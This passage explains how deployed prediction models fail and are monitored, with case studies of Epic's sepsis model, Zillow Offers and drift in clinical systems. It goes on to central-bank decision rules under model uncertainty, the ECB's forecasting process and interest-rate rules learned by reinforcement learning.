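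The refitted model is accurate, but more patients deteriorate under it than under the first model (26.7% against 20%). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between wanting accurate predictions and wanting to influence what happens, and a hospital mostly wants the second. Its model should therefore predict what would happen without extra care, which means recording who received that care and adjusting for it when refitting.

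The stable model has an average squared error of 0.196, but predicting 32.5% would lower it to 0.189 because the extra care makes outcomes more uniform. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a bank charges a borrower more because it expects a default, the higher payments may cause one, and the model will then look correct in the bank's records.

### The Epic sepsis model

Two well-known failures often serve as examples of models that a changing world broke. In both cases much of the trouble had other causes.

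Epic Systems makes software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019.

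The test's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic's documents reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan result was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

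These figures don't show drift, because the test covered a single period that began the year Epic released the model, so it could not show whether the model had once worked better at Michigan. There are better explanations for the poor performance. One of the researchers said in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by reproducing their judgment. The model's coefficients were the same everywhere, and its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The failure was mainly one of validation,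 and a test on local patients before the first alert would probably have revealed it.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can fit to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one had 0.65 to 0.84. But catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

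The data came from the period right after each site installed the new version, so they don't show how well it will perform over time. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes to resell, with an algorithm helping to set its offers. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On November 2, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them, and forecast another $240–265 million of losses in the next quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected.

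Prices were changing fast, but a model that lags behind a rising market bids too low. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* describes court documents that attribute a missed buying target in June 2021 to algorithms "under-modeling" the rise in prices. Bidding too low loses purchases, whereas the write-down came from paying too much. Drift could still have contributed later if the model had come to expect rapid price growth and that growth then slowed.

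Investors who sued Zillow allege that people caused much of the overpayment. The court's order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) describes their claim that a programme called Project Ketchup, meant to catch up with competitors, let purchasing managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cited a report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the write-down was about 8% of a typical price. A 7% increase on every offer would account for most of that, but 7% is the alleged maximum, and the court had not tested the allegations at trial.

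Adverse selection may also have played a part. Suppose half the homes in an area are worth $420,000 and half $380,000, but the algorithm has no data on what separates them, such as a view or a damp cellar. The company offers $400,000 for each, which is right on average. When homes normally take a long time to sell, a quick sale might be worth $25,000 to an owner, so both kinds of owner accept and the company breaks even before costs. When homes sell within weeks, a quick sale might be worth only $5,000, so owners of the better homes refuse and the company loses $20,000 on every home it buys. The algorithm's valuations are still as accurate across all local homes as they were before, so a test on those homes would not reveal the problem.

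*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studies companies that buy homes this way, and a 2022 revision considers Zillow's exit. In June 2021, homes typically went under contract within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. In their simulation of such a fast market, about 80% of the homes that looked good to the buying company were poor ones. Their model implies that these companies should have bought fewer homes in 2021. Zillow's competitors seem to have done so, but Zillow kept expanding, and Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why.

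Zillow has denied committing fraud. On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal against the investors' class action, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Corso (2026) reported in *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit* that the company agreed later that month to pay $212.5 million to settle the suit.

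### How deployed models age

To measure drift, researchers need to follow an unchanged model in one place. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four unchanged systems in a large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. The table gives their AUC and calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC at validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC afterwards | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope afterwards |
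|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

For systems A and B, calibration worsened well before AUC did, so the models still ranked patients almost as well as before even though their probabilities had become unreliable. A calibration slope of 0.71, on its own, means that a reported 6% chance of error is really about 12%. The same gap made the model in the earlier deferral example keep cases it should have deferred.

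The first drop in each row may partly reflect optimistic validation, since organisations install models that have just tested well. The further decline after six months is better evidence of drift. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. Laboratory values, for example, had often not arrived when the model ran. Kopanitsa treats these links as associations. The study has a single author and covers four anonymous systems and one organisation, so the size of the decline may not apply elsewhere.

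*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained suicide-risk models on older and older hospital records and tested them on recent patients. The method that held up best in the short term was designed to withstand drift, but it still lost an average of 2.6% of its AUC when the records were two years old and 7.7% when they were eight years old. The method that held up best over eight years lost 5.2%.

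### How long an alarm takes

An institution can monitor a model's inputs, calibration and errors. Inputs are available immediately. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one laboratory value in mid-2023, and that Clalit could rerun the model with and without a correction to see how its predictions changed. But input monitoring cannot detect when a familiar input comes to mean something different, and it also flags harmless shifts.

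The institution checks calibration by comparing the predicted number of outcomes with the actual number. If a model's probabilities imply 30 defaults among 200 borrowers and 45 default, the excess is about three standard errors. This check adjusts for the mix of cases, because riskier borrowers also raise the predicted number. A count of errors does not adjust for the mix, and in the earlier example it would have risen from 56 to 94.

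An error count is still the simplest basis for a control chart, which factories have long used to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Say a model decides 200 cases a month and normally gets 10% of them wrong. The standard error of the monthly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors above normal goes off at 16.4%, or 33 or more errors in a month.

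If the true error rate rises to 15%, the model makes 30 errors in an average month, too few to set off the alarm. The count reaches 33 or more by chance in only about 30% of months, so the alarm takes an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, months to go off. More than one time in ten, it takes over six months. The model makes ten extra wrong decisions a month, or an average of about 33 before the alarm goes off. If outcomes arrive six months late, the average delay rises to 9.3 months and the model makes 93 extra wrong decisions.

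An alarm set at a lower threshold of two standard errors (29 errors or more) would go off sooner, after about 1.6 months plus any delay in outcomes. But it would also give a false alarm about every three years, compared with once in nearly 30 years at three standard errors.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, also counts months that are bad but not bad enough to set off an alarm alone. Each month the institution adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 25, halfway between the 20 errors it normally expects and the 30 it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. Starting from zero, 29 errors one month and 31 the next bring the total to 4 and then to 10, which sets off the alarm although neither month reached 33.

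This chart detects the rise to 15% in a little over two and a half months, with no more false alarms than the three-standard-error rule. The CUSUM method does much better than that rule with small changes. If the error rate rose only to 12%, the three-standard-error alarm would take more than two years on average to detect it, while a CUSUM chart tuned to that change would take about ten months. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that researchers have already used CUSUM charts to monitor clinical AI.

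When outcomes arrive six months late, the better chart prevents only about seven of the 93 extra wrong decisions. Getting outcomes sooner would help more. A lender might count missed payments after two months instead of waiting a year for defaults, as long as early missed payments still predict default.

Outcomes can also mislead when people act on the predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that if a doctor prevents the harm a model predicted, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record. With sepsis, the opposite can happen. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified cases partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompts those orders is more likely to look correct. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version came in, which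 makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

The condition that triggers revalidation matters as much as the monitoring itself. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that reviews calibration quarterly but requires revalidation only if the model's AUC falls below 0.72 or the outcome's frequency shifts by more than 10%. None of Kopanitsa's four systems would have met either condition, even though calibration slopes fell as low as 0.69. The plan was for a different model, but an AUC limit alone would have missed the calibration problem in all four. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring after deployment.

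An alarm doesn't settle whether to withdraw the model's authority, and refitting it takes time and data.

### How much old data to keep

Recent cases are relevant but few, while older cases are plentiful but may be out of date. When drift is gradual, the best compromise depends on its speed. Suppose an institution wants to estimate the current rate of an outcome, sees *n* cases a month, and uses the last *m* months. The average case is *m*/2 months old, so if the rate drifts by *d* a month, the estimate is off by *dm*/2. Its variance is *v*/(*nm*), where *v* is the variance of a single outcome. The expected squared error is

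(*dm*/2)² + *v*/(*nm*),

which is smallest when *m*³ = 2*v*/(*nd*²).

With 200 cases a month and a rate near 10%, *v* is 0.09. If the rate drifts by 0.2 percentage points a month, the best window is about six months, and the typical error is 1.1 points. The error would rise to 2.4 points with two years of data and to 2.1 with only the last month. If drift is four times slower, the best window is about 15 months. The institution rarely knows how fast the rate is drifting, but it can try several windows on past data and see which would have best predicted the months that followed.

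After an abrupt change, a model's maintainers must decide how soon to drop the old data. If the rate jumps from 10% to 15%, an estimate from the old data will be five points too low, however many old cases there are. An estimate from one month of new cases, 200 in all, has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is already a better guide to the overall rate. But if those cases are divided among 40 groups of patients, each group has only five, and the standard errors rise to about 16 points. A sensible first step is therefore to correct the model's overall level with new data and keep its old weights, then re-estimate the weights as cases accumulate. That works if the change affected everyone similarly. If it changed how particular inputs relate to the outcome, the old weights may cause larger errors than new weights estimated from few cases.

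Updating a model continually avoids the need to choose dates for refitting but makes the model harder to validate. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* points out that if a model changes with every new case, each version can be tested only on the next case. The paper suggests checking every prediction against its outcome when the outcome arrives. This tests the updating procedure rather than each version of the model.

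### Whether experts cope better with change

People can learn about a change before it appears in the data. New York's judges knew about the 2020 bail changes as soon as the legislature passed them in 2019, but a score could not reflect them until defendants released under the new rules had kept or missed their court dates. Buchak and colleagues note that early in the pandemic, most companies that bought homes by algorithm temporarily stopped without waiting for a year of sales data. In the example with late outcomes, someone who notices the problem by the end of the first month could prevent 83 of the 93 extra wrong decisions.

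People can know that something has changed without knowing what the change will do. The judges knew the new law but had never seen how defendants would behave under it. If the allegations about Zillow are true, its managers recognised that the algorithm lagged the market and then overcorrected. Forecasters had a similar problem with euro area inflation after 2021.

Experiments suggest that people both underreact and overreact to signs of change. In a 2005 study, the psychologists Cade Massey and George Wu showed participants a series of coloured balls and asked how likely it was that the source had switched. Participants knew how often switches happened and how informative each ball was. They reacted too little when switches were common and the evidence was clear, and too much when switches were rare and the evidence was noisy. Many institutions are closer to the second situation, with long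 stable periods and noisy monthly results. However, an expert's main advantage in practice is private information, and the participants had none about the source.

Even a perceptive expert will raise many false alarms if breaks are rare. Suppose a break happens in 2% of months, and an expert reports 80% of real breaks but mistakenly reports a break in 10% of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months she reports 16 real breaks and 98 false ones, so only 14% of her reports are right. An institution that changed its decisions after every report would usually be making a mistake.

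It could still use each report as a reason to check. At the earlier cost of 2 per review, checking a month's 200 cases would cost 400. Catching a real break eight months sooner prevents 83 wrong decisions, which saves 8,300 at 100 each. Since 14% of reports are correct, the average saving is about 1,160 per report, well above the cost of the check. This assumes reviewers can tell from the files that the error rate has risen.

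## Choosing an action when every model may be wrong

A central bank has to decide on interest rates at every scheduled meeting, even when it distrusts all its models of the economy. It cannot put off the decision until data show which model is right, because leaving rates unchanged is also a decision. Economists have developed several rules for acting under this kind of doubt, but different rules can lead to opposite actions in the same situation.

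### How strongly to act when the effect is uncertain

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how hard a policymaker should push when unsure how much effect each push has. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by *T* percentage points. Each unit of action lowers it by an amount with mean *b* and variance *v*, and the bank's loss is the square of the gap between the result and the target. An action of size *a* then has an expected loss of

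(*T* − *ba*)² + *va*².

The first part is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variability that the action itself creates. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −2*b*(*T* − *ba*) + 2*va* = 0. Solving for *a* gives

*a* = *Tb* / (*b*² + *v*).

If *b* is 1 and *v* is 0.25, the bank should act at 80% of full strength. To lower inflation by 2 points, it would choose an action of 1.6, with an expected loss of 0.8. An action of 2 would hit the target on average, but its expected loss would be 1.0. Economists call this weaker response "attenuation".

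Only doubt about the effect of the bank's action is a reason for it to act less. Other things, such as oil prices, may also push inflation up or down, but if those movements are unrelated to the effect of the action, they add the same amount to the expected loss whatever the bank does.

Some kinds of uncertainty can justify stronger action, as Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 for uncertainty about how long inflation persists. Suppose inflation is 1 point above target, the central bank can act only once, and a fixed share of any remaining gap survives each quarter. Measure the loss by adding up the squared gaps. If the share is 0.8 and the bank does nothing, the loss is 1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + … = 2.78. If the share is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the average loss is 3.61, because the loss rises more at 0.9 than it falls at 0.7. Now suppose that closing a fraction *a* of the gap reduces output,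 which adds 3*a*² to the loss. The best fraction to close is *C*/(*C* + 3), where *C* is the average loss from doing nothing. That is 48% when the bank knows the share is 0.8 and 55% when it could be 0.7 or 0.9.

Uncertainty may also weaken the bank's tools. Ciccarelli (2026), in *Central Banking economic modelling for forecasting and policy analysis*, presents European Central Bank (ECB) estimates that interest rates have less effect in very uncertain times, because households and firms put off borrowing and investing. He concludes that central banks may then need stronger or more persistent action. Brainard's formula also gives a stronger action if uncertainty mainly lowers the average effect. If *b* falls from 1 to 0.7 and *v* stays at 0.25, the best action rises from 0.8*T* to 0.95*T*. A central bank that responds to uncertainty by moving slowly may therefore be doing the opposite of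 what it should, depending on what it is uncertain about.

### Several models and no agreement

Brainard's rule requires a mean and a variance for the effect, so it needs a model whose form is roughly right. Suppose instead that inflation has jumped and a central bank has three rival models of what happens next. In model A, the jump fades by itself. In model B, it feeds into wages and lasts. In model C, commercial banks are so weak that higher interest rates would deepen a recession that is coming anyway. The central bank gives the models probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%.

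The table shows the loss from three policies under each model, in invented units, followed by the quantity that each decision rule minimizes. The "simple rule" raises rates in small steps while inflation stays above target.

| Policy | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Average loss | Average after a bad shift | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold rates | 1 | 10 | 12 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12 | 8 |
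| Raise sharply | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 16 | 7 |
| Simple rule | 4 | 4 | 14 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 14 | 3 |

Model averaging weights each loss by the probability of the model, and the sharp rise has the lowest average loss. If model C stays at 10% and model B falls below about 63%, the simple rule has a lower average loss than the sharp rise. As data arrive, the bank can update the probabilities by multiplying each one by the probability its model assigned to the new data, then rescaling them to sum to 1. As with weights on forecasts, the results can be poor when there is little data.

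Averaging also cannot give weight to a model that nobody has thought of, and a model that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the data show. Dominitz and Manski discuss how, in 2005, Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent tried to explain why the Federal Reserve was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s by assuming that it averaged over three models. Cogley and Sargent's analysis starts in 1960, before economists had developed two of the three. They gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%, but a real central banker in 1959 could not have given any probability to models that did not yet exist.

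Robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought to monetary policy from engineering, does not assign probabilities to the alternative models. The central bank starts with one approximating model and considers a set of other models around it. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across the set is least bad. Hansen and Sargent limit the set using relative entropy, which measures how far another model's probabilities are from those of the approximating model.

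The table can illustrate the idea with a cruder limit. If the approximating model assigns probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, up to 20 percentage points might be allowed to move to wherever they do most harm. For the sharp rise, the worst shift is from model B to model C, which adds 0.2 × (16 − 2) = 2.8 to the average loss. The simple rule is then the best choice, with a worst-case average loss of 7.0. But the bank should choose the sharp rise if the limit is below 10 points, the simple rule between 10 and 65, and no change in rates above that. Somebody has to set the limit by judging how wrong the model might be.

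With no limit, the bank considers only each policy's worst loss and holds rates. Its choice then depends entirely on model C, even though the bank gives that model a 10% probability and every policy does badly under it.

Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each policy with the best one available under the same model. Holding rates has a loss of 12 under model C, but no other policy does better there, so its regret is zero. Its largest regret is 8, under model B. The sharp rise has a regret of 7 under model A. The simple rule never has a regret above 3, so the bank should choose it. A known drawback is that adding a third policy can change the ranking of the other two, because the new policy may be the best under one of the models.

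Dominitz and Manski extend minimax regret to models that are possible only to a degree. They multiply each regret by the model's degree of membership, a number from 0 to 1. These numbers need not add up to one, so the bank can take one model more seriously without taking another less seriously. Suppose the membership is 0.2 for model A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C. The largest weighted regret is then 1.6 for the sharp rise, 2 for the simple rule and 8 for holding rates, so the bank should raise rates sharply.

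The same weighting often fails with a pure worst-case rule. If results are gains instead of losses, a gain of 10 under a model with a membership of 0.1 counts as 1, which is less than a gain of 5 under a model with full membership. The barely possible model then determines the worst case because of its low membership.

Dominitz and Manski propose bounding how each policy might perform if no listed model is true. If the bank can say only that every loss would lie between 0 and 20, every policy has a possible regret of 20, and minimax regret cannot distinguish between them. If the bank has reason to believe that the simple rule would stay within 3 points of the best policy even in an unfamiliar economy, the simple rule still has the lowest maximum regret. So the bank can use minimax regret to choose a policy when every listed model may be wrong only if it knows something about how its policies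 would perform in that case.

Many economists favour simple rules for this reason. The simple rule is not the best policy under any of the three models, but it is never far from the best. A policy tuned to one model can exploit details that another model lacks, and may do badly if those details are wrong. The standard example is John Taylor's 1993 rule, which sets the interest rate at

*r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y*,

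where *r* is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, π is inflation, and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. If *r* is 2, inflation is 4% and the output gap is 1%, the rule gives 7.5%. It needs no forecast, but nobody can observe *r* or *y* directly, so estimates of both come from models too.

### What an expert's belief is worth

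If an expert could rule out model C, the worst losses would be 10 for holding rates, 8 for the sharp rise and 4 for the simple rule. A bank using the worst-case rule would switch to the simple rule, and its worst possible loss would fall from 12 to 4. Experts can rarely rule out a model entirely, but *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) shows that a much vaguer belief can also improve a policy's guarantees.

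In his example, a parent company wants to recommend a new range to one of its shops, chosen from four products priced at $2, $10, $31 and $40. When the shop offered the $10 and $31 products, half the customers bought each, for an average of $20.50. When it offered the $2, $31 and $40 products, half bought the cheapest and half the most expensive, for an average of $21. Many models of what customers want are consistent with these sales, and no new range earns more than $21 under all of them. A company that guards against the worst model would therefore keep the existing range.

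The company also believes that the shop's manager, who meets the customers, probably did not choose badly. It can therefore discard every model under which the best possible range would earn far more than $21, since under those models the manager would have chosen very badly. The worst case among the remaining models is less severe. The table shows what the company can then guarantee if it switches to the $10, $31 and $40 products.

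| The manager's better range was | Guaranteed change in revenue |
|---|---|
| Within 20% of the best possible | At least +10.4% |
| Within 25% | At least +8.0% |
| Within 30% | At least +5.2% |
| Possibly much further from the best | No worse than −2.4% |

This reasoning can guarantee a gain of at most 13.7%. Sturt proves that the maximum equals the gap between two amounts, provided that finding the worst model for a given policy is a convex problem (roughly, any blend of two possible models must also be possible). The first amount, $21 here, is what the company can guarantee if it must choose a range before learning which model is true. The second, $23.875, is what it could earn under the least favourable model if it knew the model before choosing. If the two amounts are equal, this kind of belief cannot improve the guarantee, however good the expert is.

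This uses expertise differently from an override. The company looks at the guarantee for each strength of belief and decides which is plausible. The manager never compares the new range with the old one, and nobody has to turn a hunch into a number in advance. Sturt also considers an emergency dispatcher who expects floods to delay every route across a city but does not know where the water is.

The belief can be wrong for ordinary reasons, for example if the manager was trying to increase market share instead of revenue. The sales figures are also invented and have no sampling error, so they show that a vague belief can be valuable but not how valuable it usually is.

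### How the European Central Bank divides the work

The ECB, which sets interest rates for the euro area, divides authority among models, staff and a committee instead of applying any one of these decision rules. Its economists and those of the national central banks update their projections each quarter. As Ciccarelli describes the process, they start from the previous projection and simulate the effect of new assumptions, such as different oil prices or exchange rates. They then add new data, short-term forecasts and any revisions to long-term trends to produce a model-based projection.

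Staff can use their judgement to change this projection at several points. They may decide that a rise in oil prices will affect inflation differently from usual because of what caused it. They may treat a surprise in last month's data as a statistical quirk that won't last. They can also adjust for something the models leave out.

The staff then examine the risks around the adjusted projection by varying the main assumptions, estimating ranges of possible outcomes and working through scenarios. For energy, they use the range of future oil and gas prices implied by financial options, and they recalculated that range in March 2026 after war broke out in Iran. The Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks, makes the decision and is not bound by the projection.

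Formally, then, the models are only advisory. In practice, staff have more authority than this suggests, because they decide which model results to adjust and which scenarios the Council sees. The ECB also avoids depending on one model. Ciccarelli says it does not aim to build one that includes everything, and it maintains models ranging from those derived mainly from theory to purely statistical ones.

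### The inflation errors of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021, staff projected that euro area inflation would average 3.2% in 2022 and 1.8% in 2023. It averaged 8.4% and 5.4%.

Energy and food directly account for about 3.8 points, or nearly three quarters, of the 5.2-point error for 2022. Core inflation, which excludes them and covers about 70% of the price index, was 3.9% instead of the 1.9% staff had projected, which explains the other 1.4 points. In 2023, core inflation was 4.9% instead of the projected 1.7%, which accounts for most of that year's error, about 2.2 of the 3.6 points.

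This arithmetic understates energy's role, because more expensive fuel also raises the cost of producing other things. To include such effects, ECB staff re-ran one of their main models, ECB-BASE, from December 2021, using the paths that energy prices, food prices and other assumptions later took. Ciccarelli uses the results to divide the error among energy, food and other factors, such as costs raising prices more than expected. He concludes that the ECB could have done better with this model if it had known those paths.

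The re-run tests whether the model's equations turn correct assumptions into correct inflation forecasts. But nobody knew the correct assumptions at the time of the projection, and Russia invaded Ukraine two months later. The Governing Council needed a forecast that allowed for whatever energy prices might do. A good result on the re-run supports using the model to explore many possible energy prices, but it doesn't justify giving its central forecast more authority.

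### Whether staff judgement improves forecasts

Judgement can change a forecast a great deal. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues note in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) that in December 2018 the Federal Reserve's staff expected the American economy to grow by 2.4% in 2019, while the Fed's main model, FRB/US, gave 1.1%. The first official estimate of growth in 2019 was 2.3%. The staff were much closer, but a single forecast cannot show whether their adjustments usually help.

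In 2009, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright made a broader comparison between Fed staff forecasts since 1979 and statistical forecasts that used only the data available at the time. For inflation, the staff were more accurate than the best statistical methods. For growth, the staff's advantage came from knowing more about the current state of the economy. Once Faust and Wright allowed for that, neither the staff nor the large statistical models did much better than a simple extrapolation of past growth. Staff use both models and judgement, so this comparison tests their whole forecasting process rather than their adjustments alone.

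Better information about the present may also explain why forecasters disagreed just before the financial crisis. In December 2007, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the probability of negative growth at roughly 15%, according to Adrian and colleagues, while a survey of professional forecasters showed little risk. The New York Fed deals with major traders every day and supervises the largest banks, so it could see strains in credit markets that had not yet reached the economic statistics. This is private information in the usual sense, and it improved the assessment of risk more than it improved the central forecast. But a 15% probability is not a prediction of a recession, and one episode is weak evidence of skill.

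### The ECB's learned model of inflation

Since the end of 2022, the ECB has also used a learned model to forecast inflation and the risks around its projections (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The model is a quantile regression forest that can draw on 60 variables, covering inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions.

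A forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into small groups using questions such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%. To make a forecast, the program runs the current month through every tree and collects the inflation rates that followed the past months in the same groups. If inflation was below 2.0% after 16% of those months and below 2.6% after 84%, the model's range is 2.0% to 2.6%. Arce and colleagues use the 16th and 84th percentiles, so the outcome should fall outside the range about a third of the time.

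The trees can pick up relationships that a linear model would miss, such as wages mattering more when firms already expect to raise prices. But a basic forest can't forecast values outside the range of its training data. If inflation never exceeded 5% in that data, no combination of wages and energy prices will produce a forecast of 8%. The forest is therefore least reliable in an episode like 2022, when a warning would be most useful.

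Arce and colleagues compared the model's ranges for core inflation with the official projections for 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, the range was mostly or entirely above the projection, which indicated that inflation might be higher than projected. Inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points above the projection. The projection was closer to the outcome when it was nearer the middle of the range.

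These results are encouraging, but the test covered only four quarters, and the four ECB economists who ran it were assessing their own institution's model. A coin toss would have had a one-in-four chance of getting the direction of the error right in both of those quarters. Staff also updated the model's forecasts several times a quarter but produced official projections only once, so some of the model's forecasts used newer data. The errors it predicted were small compared with the 5.2 points for 2022, and Arce and colleagues do not report that its signals changed any interest-rate decision.

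In a longer evaluation published in 2025, two of these economists, Lenza and Paredes, and their co-author Moutachaker found that the forest's central forecasts moved closely with the ECB's official ones, including in ways that the ECB's mostly linear models would not explain. Staff judgement may already have been supplying a mild version of the non-linearity that the forest learns from data. Arce and colleagues suggest that such models could reduce the need for judgement to compensate for the limits of traditional models. If so, some effective authority would pass from staff to a learned model with no change in who formally decides.

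### The Bernanke review

The Bank of England also failed to foresee the rise in inflation and asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024, he reported critical shortcomings in the Bank's forecasting infrastructure and communication and made 12 recommendations, according to Scottish Financial News' *Ben Bernanke’s review sparks major changes in Bank of England’s operations*.

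investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024) lists Bernanke's main recommendations to the Bank of England, which were to give the central forecast less emphasis, add scenarios, and replace or thoroughly revise the main forecasting model. Bernanke also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a forecast as widening bands of probability. He warned that updating a forecast slightly each quarter may slow recognition of larger structural changes. ECB staff also start from their previous projection, so the warning seems to apply to them too.

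Replacing fan charts with scenarios has a cost. A scenario tells a committee how a banking crisis might unfold but not whether the probability is 2% or 20%, and the right response may depend on that. Adrian and colleagues think central banks need both, and they propose a way of attaching probabilities to scenarios. Suppose a statistical forecast puts the chance of negative growth at 20%. Growth would be negative 5% of the time under the main projection and 80% of the time under a crisis scenario. A weight *w* on the crisis matches the statistical forecast if

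0.05(1 − *w*) + 0.80*w* = 0.20,

which gives *w* = 0.2. With more outcomes and scenarios, the method looks for the weights that come closest to the whole statistical distribution. If no weights come close, the scenarios have probably missed an important risk. This offers a partial check on whether the truth might lie outside the list of models, though it relies on the statistical forecast being reasonable.

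Using the method, Adrian and colleagues found that the Fed's scenarios from December 2007 covered only part of the risk of a slump. One described a credit crunch, but the actual outcome was more extreme. The scenarios from December 2018, a calmer time, covered the risks much better. Both exercises used old documents, so they do not show whether the method would have changed a decision.

The Bank of England has adopted much of Bernanke's approach to scenarios. By November 2024, its Monetary Policy Committee was explaining its decisions with three cases for how persistent inflation might be. Dojan's *Bank of England to embark on largest reform since gaining independence* describes its wider plans. The Bank of England (2026) describes far-reaching changes, including a more prominent role for scenarios in making and explaining policy, and says that more will follow in the coming year. It will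 take longer to learn whether the changes improve decisions, because the committee sets rates only a few times a year and large shocks are rare.

### Interest-rate rules learned by computer

A learned model could also set the interest rate itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated environment and learns to favour those that earn higher rewards. Here the environment is a set of equations that describe the economy, and the reward is higher when inflation and output are close to target.

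In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) fitted equations for inflation and the output gap to American data from mid-1987 to mid-2007, then trained a program to set interest rates in the simulated economy. In a replay of the period, the learned linear rules reduced the central bank's loss by over 35%, and the non-linear rules, which were neural networks, reduced it by over 43%. All of them did better than the Fed's actual rates and common rules such as Taylor's.

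The data cover only 80 quarters, with no financial crisis like that of 2008 and no inflation like that of 2022. Hinterlang and Tänzer also assume that the equations stay the same when the bank changes its rule, which the Lucas critique gives reason to doubt. To address this, they tested their linear rules in 11 other models of the economy, where the rules generally kept inflation and output more stable than the common rules did. Simple rules are judged by whether they give tolerable results in many models, so this is good evidence for the linear rules. But they did not run this test on the neural-network rules, which had produced the largest gains.

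A later paper, *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025), simulates an economy calibrated to American data, with a lower limit of zero on interest rates and inflation expectations that can become unanchored. The central bank's learned rule reduced expected losses by 10–50% compared with Taylor rules. It kept rates higher on average, perhaps as insurance against a sudden outbreak of inflation, but cut them to zero faster and left them there longer. In this economy, the best response to danger was often to act more strongly. However, people in the simulation do not anticipate the bank's rule, and anticipating it is the main way they could undo the gains.

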